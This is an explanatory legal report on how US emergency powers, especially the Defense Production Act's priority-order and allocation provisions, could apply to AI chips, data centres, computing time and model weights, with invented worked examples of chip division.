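# Emergency national-security powers over AI production and computing power

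## What an emergency power over AI is

An emergency power is a legal power that lets a government override ordinary contracts, property rights or procedures on the grounds of an urgent threat. Most laws that grant such powers were written for older industries like steel, fuel and telephones, but their wording is often broad enough to cover the things AI runs on. US officials have already applied one of these laws, the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), to AI companies, and have threatened to use it against one.

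Governments also have two ordinary tools that resemble emergency powers. One is standing powers, such as export licensing, which they can use without declaring an emergency. The other is purchasing, where the seller can refuse the terms.

Suppose a defence ministry wants a month of processing time on ten thousand AI chips, and the data centre that owns them has promised that month to a drug company. As an ordinary buyer, the ministry can offer more money, but the owner can refuse. An export rule could stop the owner from renting the chips to someone abroad, but it would not give the ministry the use of them. An emergency power lets the ministry order the owner to serve it first, and the drug company has to wait even though it has a valid contract and has done nothing wrong.

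Some cases are hard to classify. A large customer can pressure a supplier by threatening to take its business elsewhere, which may hurt as much as an order would, though no law compels the supplier to comply. The DPA's strongest provisions do not require the president to declare an emergency, so on a strict reading it is a standing power. It still belongs with the emergency powers because Congress wrote it for a war and because it overrides other people's contracts.

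### Eight things a government can do

These powers are easier to sort by effect than by statute, because one statute can contain several of them and a single government action may draw on more than one.

| Power | What officials do | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claim priority | Put a government order ahead of a firm's other orders | A cloud company runs a military job before its commercial ones |
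| Allocate | Divide a scarce good among users and attach conditions | An agency splits a year's supply of chips among the army, hospitals and laboratories |
| Compel a product | Order a firm to make or change something it does not offer | A developer retrains a model without its usual restrictions |
| Demand information | Require records, test results or answers | A developer reports the size of its training runs and the results of its safety tests |
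| Permit coordination | Shield competitors from antitrust law while they plan together | Rival developers pool chips or share security findings |
| Stop an activity | Forbid or suspend it | A data centre halts a training run |
| Exclude a supplier | Bar its products from government systems | Agencies and their contractors remove a company's model |
| Seize | Take possession or ownership | The government runs a data centre itself, or takes a copy of a model |

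Some of these powers are much milder than others. Permitting coordination lifts a prohibition without ordering anyone to act. President Trump used the DPA this way in June 2026, in a *Presidential Determination and Delegation of Authority Under Section 708* (2026) printed in the Federal Register. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026), he cited "systemic constraints in the munitions industrial base" in the memorandum and told the defense secretary to arrange voluntary agreements to address them. Exclusion doesn't order the supplier to act either, but it can cost a company far more than a priority order, because the company is paid for filling a priority order.

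The hardest distinction to draw is between claiming priority, which requires a firm to deliver sooner what it already sells, and compelling a product, which requires it to make something it has declined to sell. With AI models, the two can look alike on paper because the government might describe either as an order for "the model".

### Five questions to ask of any such law

Some laws require a declared war or a proclaimed emergency before the power can be used. Others require only an official's judgment that the thing would be useful, so the power can be used without a war or emergency.

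A statute may give an emergency power to the president while a department two or three levels down exercises it. A company that wants to contest an order needs to know which office can change it.

A law that grants an emergency power may require findings, which are formal statements by an official that a legal condition for using the power has been met. A finding makes the government commit to a reason that a court or legislature can later examine. For instance, a critic can check a finding that a material is scarce against the market.

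An order issued under an emergency power can last for a different length of time than the statute that authorizes it. A sunset clause ends the statute on a set date unless the legislature renews it, but may not limit how long an individual order lasts.

Courts can review a decision to use an emergency power, but they tend to act late. An order that commandeers a month of computing time may expire before a judge reads the complaint. Reports to a legislature, or a vote on renewal, are sometimes more important checks.

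### What there is to command

A government can try to control six main things in AI. Chips are physical goods made by a small number of companies, and many of the most advanced come from factories in Taiwan, where an American order has no direct force. Data centres are buildings that house those chips and the cooling and network equipment that keeps them running. They use a lot of electricity, so a government that controls the power supply has some control over the data centres and everything that depends on them. Computing time is the use of a cloud company's machines, sold by the hour. Nobody can stockpile it, because unused hours can't be saved for later.

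Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. Seizing them differs from seizing a steel mill because an official can take a copy and leave the developer's copy intact. The developer loses secrecy and control over the weights.

Staff are the hardest to command. Title I of the DPA, which covers priority orders, expressly excludes employment contracts. That matters because a model's weights may not be much use for long without the people who understand them, particularly if the government wants the model changed.

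The DPA lets officials allocate "materials, services, and facilities". Chips, computing time and data centres fit these terms fairly easily. It is harder to say whether a model's weights fit any of them.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to help the Truman administration meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Three of the law's original seven parts, or titles, survive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The DPA no longer includes a power to seize property. Notes in the official compilation of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) record that the title containing a power to condemn property ended on 30 June 1953. Two other titles ended that April, and the controls on consumer and real estate credit were gone by the middle of the year.

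Title I lets the president require firms to accept certain contracts and perform them ahead of their other work. It also lets the president allocate scarce resources. Title VII contains the definitions, the sunset clause, the provisions for voluntary agreements, and the powers to obtain information from businesses and to block certain corporate deals.

Title III lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to support firms that will expand the supply of something the country's defense needs. The law firm Pillsbury also lists equity investments. Companies can decline the money. The president, or sometimes an agency head, must usually first issue a formal determination that the need exists. The Congressional Research Service notes in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) that purchases and subsidies above $50 million to meet a single shortfall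 need an act of Congress. It also reports at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, and a Pentagon request of about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027 alone.

When a headline says a president has "invoked the Defense Production Act" (DPA), the news is often about a subsidy. Two articles from October 2026 describe cases in which nobody was forced to sell anything. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described a cash infusion for a pipeline carrying natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. The same week, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) covered a plan to spend DPA funds on refining, which the administration expected to lower fuel prices, though experts doubted it would.

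The Act's powers depend on the meaning of "national defense", which section 702(14) defines broadly. The term covers programs for military and energy production or construction, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness under the federal disaster relief law, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The definition of critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems whose loss would seriously harm national security, the economy or public health.

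The list doesn't mention AI, but its categories are broad enough to cover some AI work and infrastructure. A model for the army counts as military production, a power plant for a data centre is energy construction, and a large cloud network is at least arguably critical infrastructure. A purely commercial chatbot would be hard to fit into any category, though officials could try to cover it through its maker's other work. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense", and the list's broad wording makes the complaint understandable.

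The statute gives nearly all of this authority to the president, who has delegated most of it. Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in March 2012, divides the Title I authority by type of resource. The Department of Agriculture has authority over food, Energy over energy, Health and Human Services over health resources, Transportation over civil transport, Defense over water, and Commerce over everything else. Commerce therefore has authority over chips, data centres and computing time, and Energy has authority over electricity.

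Before any of the six can act, the order also requires the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security to determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. For a military AI project, the Pentagon would make that determination, and Commerce would have the authority to issue its own order.

Title I is not very strict when judged by the five questions. Its trigger is weak. The Congressional Research Service, quoting the statute, says the president may act where he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He can do so without a war or proclaimed emergency, although a bill now in the House would require one. The president and the six secretaries make the decisions.

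Section 101(b) of the Act requires two findings before the government can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and the government must be unable to meet its needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as conditions on any use of Title I, but the section does not require them for a single priority order placed with one company. An agency that wanted one developer's computing time would therefore have to show much less than one that wanted to ration chips across the country.

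Title I sets no time limit on an individual order. Review is also limited. The Act exempts its regulations from the usual federal rulemaking procedures, though it leaves in place the separate chapter of law under which people challenge agency decisions in court. The most consistent check has been the sunset clause, which requires Congress to reconsider the Act periodically.

### Whether the Act is in force

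As of 5 December 2026 the DPA is in force, and its main powers expire on 11 December unless Congress extends them again.

Congress has moved the sunset date of the Defense Production Act (DPA) from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The August 2026 report from the Congressional Research Service gives the earlier date, which was correct when the report appeared. The change is in section 2004 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September. The bill, H.R. 6500, began as an extension of trade preferences for African countries before the Senate replaced its contents. The president signed it on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). That notice mentions transport and veterans' programs but not the DPA, which may explain why the change is easy to miss. Because of the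 extension, the president could still use the DPA on 23 October, when he formally determined that shortfalls in energy production were a risk to national defense, as Jeyaretnam (2026) reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*.

The new date is also the day the government's temporary funding runs out, so the DPA's renewal is tied to a budget negotiation that has little to do with it. Congress has reauthorized the Act at least 53 times since 1950, by the Congressional Research Service's count, and the two extensions before the current series of short ones lasted five and six years. Since then the Act has had four expiry dates in under fifteen months: 30 September 2025, 30 January 2026, 30 September 2026 and now 11 December.

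It missed the first of those, and the DPA lapsed from the start of October 2025 until *Public Law 119-37* (2025) revived it on 12 November. An earlier gap, from October 1990 to August 1991, spanned all of the fighting in the Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush covered part of that gap in January 1991 with an executive order that used other statutes, including the Selective Service Act, to keep giving military orders priority.

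A lapse would not end the entire Act, because four sections have no expiry date. One bars the government from interpreting the law to allow wage or price controls, and another protects companies from liability for damages when they comply with an order. The third covers the voluntary agreements, and the fourth covers the review of foreign investments. If Congress does not vote to extend the Act by 11 December, the president will lose its priority orders, allocations, Title III money and power to demand information from industry. Competing firms could still coordinate under a government-approved plan.

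## Priority orders: the government goes first in the queue

Section 101(a)(1) of the DPA lets the president require that contracts he judges to serve the national defense take priority over all others. He may also require any firm he finds capable of the work to accept such a contract. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, calls the right to go first "queue-jumping" and describes it as the Act's workhorse. The duty to accept matters just as much, because without it a firm could avoid prioritizing a contract by refusing it.

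Congress left the details to regulation. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System under Part 700 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) implemented a 2009 law calling for rules that cover "emergency and non-emergency conditions", so the system runs all the time. BIS (2024) amended the rules effective 21 August 2024, and the online Code's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* records further changes to Part 700 in July 2026. Under the May 2025 text, a priority order, which the regulation calls a rated order, worked as follows.

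### How a priority order works

Commerce has authorized other departments, including the Pentagon, to rate orders for programs on an approved list, and it generally has no further role after that. A contracting officer can rate a purchase without a new decision from the White House or a cabinet secretary, because the written determination about national defense covers the program, not each contract. A private company can place a priority order only if it holds one itself or has explicit permission.

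The order must contain four things:

- a rating and a code for the program it supports
- a specific delivery date ("immediately" and "as soon as possible" don't count)
- the signature or electronic name of someone authorized to sign
- a statement that the order is certified for national defense use and that the supplier must follow the regulation

An agency can also add a rating to a contract it already has. The supplier must give that contract preference from the day it receives the change. This may be the easier route for AI, since an agency that already rents computing time could gain priority by amending its contract. If the change significantly alters the supplier's schedule, it counts as a new order, and the supplier gets another chance to accept or reject it.

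There are two ratings, DO and DX. A DO order outranks every unrated order, and a DX order outranks both DO and unrated orders. Commerce can also issue a directive that outranks a DX order. A higher rating only matters when the supplier can't meet all of its delivery dates. In the regulation's example, a firm holds a DO order due on 3 June and receives a DX order due on 15 July. The DX order goes first only if the firm can't meet both dates. When two orders with the same rating conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first. If the delivery dates match, the order that arrived first takes priority.

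Secondary accounts commonly state that only the secretary or deputy secretary of defense may approve a DX rating, but the regulation's sections on priority ratings contain no such requirement. In *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, counts five layers of law behind Title I, the lowest of which is each department's internal rules. A limit of this kind would belong in that layer. If it is there, the Pentagon could relax it without changing Part 700.

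A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and must explain any rejection in writing. Orders for emergency preparedness can set deadlines as short as six hours if a hazard has occurred, or twelve if one is imminent, so a cloud company with no lawyer available at the weekend could miss them.

### When a firm can refuse

By default, a firm must accept every priority order and may not charge more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable ordinary order. It cannot refuse because it is fully booked if the existing bookings are unrated or carry a lower rating.

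The firm must refuse a delivery date it cannot meet, and it must refuse a DO order that would interfere with a DO or DX order it has already accepted. A new DX order takes priority over all orders except earlier DX orders. When the firm refuses, it must offer the earliest date it can meet, so the agency gets a later place in the queue.

A firm may also choose to reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment, or if the order is for something the firm doesn't supply. It may also reject an order from a buyer, other than the government, that makes the item or performs the service itself. A firm that uses any of these grounds may not discriminate among customers.

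A firm may also refuse to supply something that it produces or acquires only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. This exception could matter a great deal in AI, because a developer that trains models on its own chips and rents none of them out could refuse an order for raw computing time. If it had rented out a fifth of its capacity in that time, it would have to accept priority orders up to at least that share. The exception would be much less useful to the big cloud companies, which rent chips to the public every day.

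Commerce can override all the grounds described here, mandatory and optional, because the regulation introduces both lists with the words "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". Each ground therefore protects a company only if Commerce does not step in. There are separate disputes over how far Commerce could go in ordering a product that a firm has never sold, and over whether a developer's limits on how customers use its model count as terms of sale.

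### How the rating travels down the supply chain

A firm that receives a priority order must place priority orders of its own for the things it needs to fill it. In the regulation's example, a company making a navigation system under a DO rating must put the same rating on its order for semiconductors, and the semiconductor supplier must do the same with its own suppliers. Orders below a threshold of at least $125,000 are exempt if the firm can get delivery on time without a rating.

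Priority ratings work better for missiles than for data centres. A missile's chips are delivered as part of the product, while a cloud company keeps its chips and might want more of them to serve the government without displacing other customers. But a firm needs specific permission to use a rating to buy production equipment or items for expanding its plant, so a rated order for computing time probably doesn't give the provider priority at the chipmaker without that permission. The rating also doesn't bind chip factories in Taiwan.

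Commerce's priority rules do not cover electricity, which the Energy Department handles, so an order for computing time would not secure the power to run the computers. The rules also exclude certain communications services that a separate executive order covers. A cloud company might argue that this exclusion applies to some of its network services, but it would have trouble making that case for chip rentals.

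### Penalties for refusing and protection for complying

Under section 103 of the Act, a person who willfully disobeys a priority order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to matter much to a large AI company, but its executives would take the possibility of prison seriously. Section 706 also lets the government ask a federal court to order the company to comply.

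A firm can ask Commerce for an adjustment or exception if an order causes exceptional hardship, and can appeal if Commerce says no. It must keep complying in the meantime unless Commerce grants interim relief. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against the AI developer Anthropic. Rozenshtein thought a company in that position would most likely comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. The judge would have little case law for guidance. Baker found a "surprising lack of litigation" over the Act outside the review of foreign investments, with most of the leading cases dating from the 1950s.

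Complying with a priority order usually means breaking a promise to someone else, so section 707 protects a firm from damages or penalties for anything it does, or fails to do, as a direct or indirect result of complying with an order under the Act. The protection holds even if a court later strikes down the order. Because section 707 has no expiry date, a customer couldn't wait for the Act to lapse and then sue.

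A federal appeals court held in 1976 that section 707's protection could cover even delays caused by informal government requests. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas had delivered jets late to Eastern Air Lines during the Vietnam War because it put military work first, often without a formal order. A cloud company that put the Pentagon's work first after a phone call would cite this case, although a formal order would be much safer.

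Section 707 gives firms a defence against liability but no right to reimbursement from the government. The Supreme Court held this in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), when it refused to make the government reimburse chemical companies for settling veterans' claims over Agent Orange, a defoliant they had supplied to the military. A cloud provider that paid an angry customer to keep its goodwill would therefore bear that cost itself. A customer with a contract under foreign law might also sue abroad, where an American statute may not bind the court.

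### How often the government uses it

Priority orders are routine. Baker reports that the Pentagon alone uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year, and the government's standard form for buying commercial products and services has a box to tick for rated orders. Most of these orders may never delay another customer, because a supplier only has to reschedule other work when it would otherwise miss a rated order's delivery date.

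Agencies have also used the power outside weapons programs. The Federal Emergency Management Agency relies on it for disaster response. According to Baker, the first Trump administration used priority ratings eighteen times in the second half of 2020 to direct raw materials to makers of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. The Biden administration then used them to help Merck manufacture Johnson & Johnson's vaccine.

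Rozenshtein notes that the government regularly uses priority orders to buy software and IT services, and he considers its authority to claim faster access to an existing AI product well established. The published discussion of priority orders for large blocks of AI computing time is about what the government could do. Baker suggested in 2021 that it might claim priority for chip production or cloud computing. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge 2024) proposed using Title I to move the government to the front of the line for graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work, so that it could build a public cloud.

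Dodge assumes that the president would first have to find the chips scarce and essential, but the Act doesn't require that for a single priority order. The plan's bigger difficulty is that a cloud built for public research would need a convincing link to national defense, which a military AI project would have from the start.

If the Act lapses on 11 December, agencies will lose the power to issue new priority contracts under it or add ratings to unrated ones. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* argues that agencies could still place new rated orders under umbrella contracts that already carry a rating. An agency with such a contract for cloud services might then still get priority for new orders. Part 700 rests partly on the Selective Service Act, which President George H. W. Bush used as a fallback in 1991, so a lapse wouldn't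 remove every legal basis for putting military orders first.

### An invented example

Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 AI chips. Commercial customers have rented 90,000 of them and 10,000 are idle. The Pentagon sends a DO order for 20,000 chips for 60 days, from 1 April to 30 May, at the provider's usual price of $3 per chip per hour.

The provider normally rents out chips and could free up enough of them in time, so it has to accept the order. It uses the 10,000 idle chips first and takes the other 10,000 from commercial customers. The regulation's priority sections don't rank those customers against one another, so the provider can keep serving its most valuable customers and cut off a university, as long as its choice doesn't interfere with the rated order.

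Before April another defense program sends a DX order for 30,000 chips over the same 60 days. The DX order has the higher rating, but the provider can fill both orders by taking another 30,000 chips from commercial customers. The DX order would displace the DO order only if it were too large for the provider to fill both. The table shows how the chips would be divided in each case, including one in which the DX order is for 90,000.

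| Situation | DX order | DO order | Commercial customers | Idle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before any order | 0 | 0 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| DO order for 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| DX order for 30,000 follows | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| DX order for 90,000 follows instead | 90,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

With the largest DX order, every commercial customer loses its chips and the DO program gets half of what it ordered. The provider must immediately tell the DO program, explain the delay and give it a new date. If the program objects, it can ask for help under *Special Priorities Assistance* in the Code of Federal Regulations. If the order for 90,000 chips had carried only a DO rating, the provider would have had to reject it for the requested dates and offer the earliest date it could meet.

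Real data centres would run into conflicts sooner, because a large training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them. Chips scattered across several buildings are a poor substitute. If the provider had one suitable cluster of 30,000 chips and both programs needed it, the DX order would take all of it, even if 50,000 ordinary chips were still serving commercial customers.

The provider could refuse if the Pentagon wouldn't pay the normal rate. It could also refuse any part of the order that required a service it doesn't offer, such as supplying engineers to train the Pentagon's model. An earlier booking or a higher offer from a commercial customer wouldn't be a valid reason to refuse.

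The displaced customers bear the loss. The Pentagon's DO order buys 28.8 million chip-hours for $86.4 million. Half of those hours come from idle chips and half from customers who would have paid $43.2 million, so the provider's revenue rises by $43.2 million. The displaced customers keep their money but lose 14.4 million chip-hours they had planned around. Some will pay more elsewhere and others will finish late. Section 707 prevents them from recovering those losses from the provider if complying with the order caused them. If the provider cut off 40,000 chips' worth of customers when the order required only 10,000, it would struggle to claim protection for the rest.

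The US Government Accountability Office raised the same concern about semiconductors in a 2022 report that Dodge cites. It warned that a defense order can hurt a customer already short of chips, such as a maker of lifesaving medical equipment. An agency placing a single priority order doesn't have to weigh that customer's needs against its own.

### What priority cannot do

A buyer can't use a priority order to build up a reserve. The regulation forbids using a rating to get supplies earlier than needed, or to get more than needed, except when rounding up to the smallest quantity a supplier sells. The agency also has to pay, so its budget limits how much it can claim. In the example, using 20,000 chips for 60 days costs more than $86 million, and a year at the same rate would cost about $526 million.

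A priority order also doesn't decide what happens to the chips that the government doesn't buy. In the example, the provider can rent the 80,000 chips left after the DO order to whomever it likes. To reserve some for hospitals or keep them from foreign customers, the government would need an allocation. Commerce issued one in 2026 that controls who may buy certain battery and tungsten scrap, even when the government isn't buying any. From 27 August, American sellers of the scrap had to reserve all of their monthly sales for US persons unless Commerce granted an exception (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

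Priority also doesn't change the product. An agency with priority access to an AI model gets its answers sooner, but from the same model and with the same built-in refusals that other customers get. If the agency wants the developer to retrain the model without those refusals, priority won't help.

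## Allocation: dividing scarce chips, computing time and electricity

A priority order covers only what the government buys, while allocation lets officials decide who gets the rest. Section 101(a)(2) of the DPA, printed in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president divide materials, services and facilities among users "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for the national defense.

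"Manner" presumably covers the method, such as a quota or a ban on certain sales. "Conditions" would let officials attach terms, such as requiring a laboratory to use its computing time only for vaccine research. "Extent" sets the share, which Baker thinks could be all of a scarce resource. He calls the wording "broad, if not breathtaking", and wrote in 2021 that neither officials nor companies had had occasion to test what the three words mean.

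### The two findings

Under section 101(b), the president can control how a material is distributed across the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market.

To illustrate the second finding, suppose the military needs 30% of the country's memory chips. If it takes them through priority orders, the loss falls on the customers last in the queue, and a maker of heart monitors might get no chips. An allocation could spread the shortage across all customers, so officials can defend it as the less harmful way to meet the same need.

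The limit dates from June 1953, when Congress ended most government control of civilian goods but kept an exception for severe shortages. Under the Commerce Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions* (1998), the commerce secretary must also put the findings in writing and send them through two senior White House advisers to the president, who must approve them.

The findings can be very short. In March 2020 President Trump declared in one sentence of an executive order that the "health and medical resources" needed to fight COVID-19 met the test. He cited no figures on supply, and he let the health secretary add items later. A president could make a similarly short finding about AI chips.

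### Set-asides, directives and allotments

Commerce can issue three types of allocation order:

| Type | Effect | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | A firm reserves capacity for priority orders that the government expects to place | A cloud company keeps some of its chips free for military work |
| Directive | A firm must do something or stop doing it | A data centre moves chips from a commercial project to a hospital network |
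| Allotment | Officials fix the maximum quantity available for a particular defense-related use | A weapons program may use up to 5,000 chips |

The Energy Department's rule, which FindLaw reproduces, has the same three types.

Commerce may use allocation orders only when priority orders can't meet defense needs or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. It may not ration goods or services at the retail level, which presumably rules out limits on individual chatbot subscriptions. Before acting, it must write a plan that gives the percentages or quantities involved and assesses the effect on the civilian market. Each order must have specific start and end dates.

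Commerce must also spread allocation orders equitably among suppliers, and it may not make any firm give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order that took 40% of one cloud company's chips and none of its rivals' would be open to challenge.

Firms have less room to refuse an allocation order than a priority order. They must accept every allocation order, and a firm that can't fully comply must explain why and do as much as it can. The allocation rules have no exception for things a firm produces only for its own use, so a developer that rents out none of its chips couldn't refuse a directive on that ground.

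### The Korean War's Controlled Materials Plan

The fullest precedent under the DPA is the Controlled Materials Plan, which began in July 1951 and revived a Second World War scheme of the same name. It covered steel, copper and aluminium. Most manufactured goods needed at least one of these metals, so officials who controlled the metals didn't have to ration products such as lorries and refrigerators separately.

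The plan ran in three-month cycles. Government agencies estimated how much of each metal their programs would need. Central officials compared the total with what the mills could produce, cut the requests to fit, and gave each agency an allotment. Each agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed shares to their suppliers. A manufacturer with an allotment could place an order that a mill had to accept, within limits. Makers of civilian goods got their allotments from the National Production Authority, the Commerce Department agency that ran the plan.

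Priority ratings alone would not have achieved this, because a rating determines which orders are filled first but doesn't limit how much buyers order. Early in the Second World War, agencies gave high ratings to more orders than suppliers could fill, which made the ratings much less useful. Allotments avoided the problem because officials could keep the total allotted within what the mills could make. Commerce might face the same problem if several large AI programs all held the higher DX rating.

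Like the three metals, chips come from a few companies and go into a great many products. But a ton of steel is much the same from any mill, while an hour on a new AI chip can be worth several on an old one, so a plan for compute would need a way to convert between them. It would also have to account for how the chips are connected. American mills made most of the steel that the metals plan divided, but many of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

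### How often officials have used allocation since

In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued a rule that allocated certain masks, respirators and gloves to domestic use and barred their export without its approval. Customs officers held shipments while FEMA decided whether to allow the export, buy the goods or return them to the American market. The rule was an allocation because it controlled who could receive the equipment even when the government wasn't buying it. Baker overlooked it in writing that the executive branch appeared not to have used allocation since the Korean War, apart from designating civilian aircraft for emergency military use.

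Other pandemic measures are harder to classify. Rozenshtein counts the redirection of medical supplies, vaccines and test kits under both Trump and Biden as a use of the Act's compelled-contracting and allocation powers. Baker describes much of what the Biden administration did as "soft" allocation, meaning that officials influenced who got supplies by choosing which contracts to prioritize. Legally, these were still priority orders. Baker was right that allocation had been rare but should have included the 2020 rule.

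Allocation has since become less rare. The 2026 order reserved battery and tungsten scrap for US buyers. On 13 March 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered Sable Offshore, a Texas oil company, to restart a California pipeline that had been shut since a spill in 2015. The Department of Energy's *Pipeline Capacity Prioritization and Allocation Order* (2026) directs Sable to "prioritize and allocate" transport services for oil from its offshore field. The order remains in force until the conditions behind it "abate" or the department directs otherwise.

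Sable wanted the order, which cites a request from the company's lawyers. The State of California's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) alleges that Sable was short of money and asked Wright to issue the order. In practice, it mainly let Sable get around state regulators. In 2021, Baker had urged officials to ask the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel how far the allocation power goes. Dodge and Tucker (2026) recount in *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels* that the office issued an opinion days before the Sable order, supporting the government's power to make the company operate and to override state law.

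Courts have begun to examine the question too. *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that on 19 August Judge Stephen Wilson refused to block the restart and held that the DPA implicitly lets the federal government override state law. A month earlier, in a related case, Judge Dolly Gee had read the Act more narrowly. She dismissed Sable's suit over county permits because the company hadn't identified any existing contracts that prioritized ones would displace. California appealed Judge Wilson's ruling to the Ninth Circuit. Legal experts told Goldberg they couldn't recall a federal appeals court deciding whether the DPA overrides state laws on energy projects.

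If Judge Wilson's reading stands, a data-centre company could ask for a similar order when a state refuses it a permit. Under Judge Gee's reasoning, the company would probably need to show that the order gives priority to actual contracts, and a general need for more computing power might not be enough.

### Whether compute fits the Act

The DPA defines "materials" to include components and products, so chips qualify. A data centre is a "facility", a term that covers buildings and services relating to their use. Rented computing time is probably a "service", which includes effort needed to develop or use an "industrial resource" or a "critical technology item". Dodge argues the graphics processing units used for AI likely qualify as one or both of these.

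Whether computing time counts as a material or a service could decide whether the government needs the two findings. Section 101(b) requires them for control over the distribution of a "material". In 1991 Congress added "services" to the allocation power but not to section 101(b). Commerce could therefore argue that it may divide up the country's rented computing time without finding that anything is scarce.

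A cloud company could reasonably reply that the Act's definition of materials includes services "ancillary" to their use, which arguably covers renting out a chip. Commerce might prefer to make the findings anyway, since an order based on them would be easier to defend.

The same definition includes technical information ancillary to the use of a material. This category is the closest fit for model weights, but not a very good one, because developers treat the weights as their main product and the chips as equipment for running them.

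### Whether chips are scarce and critical

Memory chips are the best current candidate for a finding of scarcity. In July, Deutscher (2026) reported in *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* that prices had risen sharply over the previous year because of demand from companies building AI data centres. Much of that demand is for high-bandwidth memory, which consists of up to a dozen memory chips stacked together and placed next to an AI processor. The industry association SEMI expected production capacity to grow by 19% a year, but demand was still expected to exceed supply. In September, Jeff Ferry of the Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group, wrote in IndustryWeek that the shortage was continuing (*Memory Chips Are in Short Supply*, 2026).

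A shortage alone doesn't satisfy section 101(b). If the Pentagon needs only a small share of the memory on sale, it could get that share through priority orders without causing much hardship, and the second finding would be hard to justify. Dodge suggested a broader argument in 2024, when the scarce chips were AI processors. He pointed to the government's use of the DPA during the 2022 baby formula shortage and proposed a similar determination that a chip shortage threatened critical infrastructure.

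An allocation might also take chips away from AI companies. They have driven up demand for memory, and officials worried about supplies for cars or medical equipment could cap the share that goes to data centres. In July, SEMI asked the White House to avoid interventions that "distort pricing or capacity decisions" and defended the long-term contracts that some buyers use to secure memory. An allocation could override those contracts. SEMI's members include the world's three largest suppliers of the main type of memory. Two of them, Samsung and SK hynix, are South Korean, so the US government would have more control over their sales in the United States than over what their factories make.

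The White House has removed data centres from the government's list of critical technologies, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR*. A company fighting an order for computing time could cite that removal. The list isn't the legal test under the DPA, which lets the president separately designate technologies as essential to defense, but the government would still find the removal awkward to explain.

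### Data centres abroad

It is unclear whether an allocation could cover an American company's data centre in another country. Section 101 doesn't mention property abroad, and US courts presume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise.

If an American cloud company had a data centre in Norway, Commerce could send the order to the company's US headquarters and argue that it was regulating decisions made there. A US court has power over the parent company, so it could enforce the order without needing control of the machines. The argument would be weaker if a Norwegian subsidiary owned the machines, and weaker still if obeying meant breaking Norwegian law.

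Baker notes that the government can use Title I to help foreign buyers. In 2003 it gave the top priority rating to GPS receivers for British forces in Iraq. Helping an ally get equipment is very different from taking control of a facility on foreign soil.

The government has a stronger case for reserving American computing power for US customers. The 2020 mask rule and the 2026 scrap order both reserved goods for domestic buyers. The Commerce Department could try the same with computing time by directing cloud companies to offer capacity in their US data centres only to US customers.

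### An invented example: setting aside 40% of a cluster

Suppose a cloud company has a cluster of 50,000 connected AI chips. One developer has rented 40,000 of them for a 60-day training run, and smaller customers are using the other 10,000. On the day the run starts, the Commerce Department sets aside 40% of the cluster, or 20,000 chips, for 120 days. It does the same at every other large provider, so displaced customers can't easily go elsewhere.

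The training run needs 2.4 million chip-days (40,000 chips for 60 days). There are 30,000 chips left for everyone, so the length of the run depends on how the company divides them.

| Situation | Developer's chips | Smaller customers' chips | Length of run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No set-aside | 40,000 | 10,000 | 60 days |
| Everyone loses 40% | 24,000 | 6,000 | 100 days |
| Smaller customers lose nothing | 20,000 | 10,000 | 120 days |
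| Developer gets all the remaining chips | 30,000 | 0 | 80 days |

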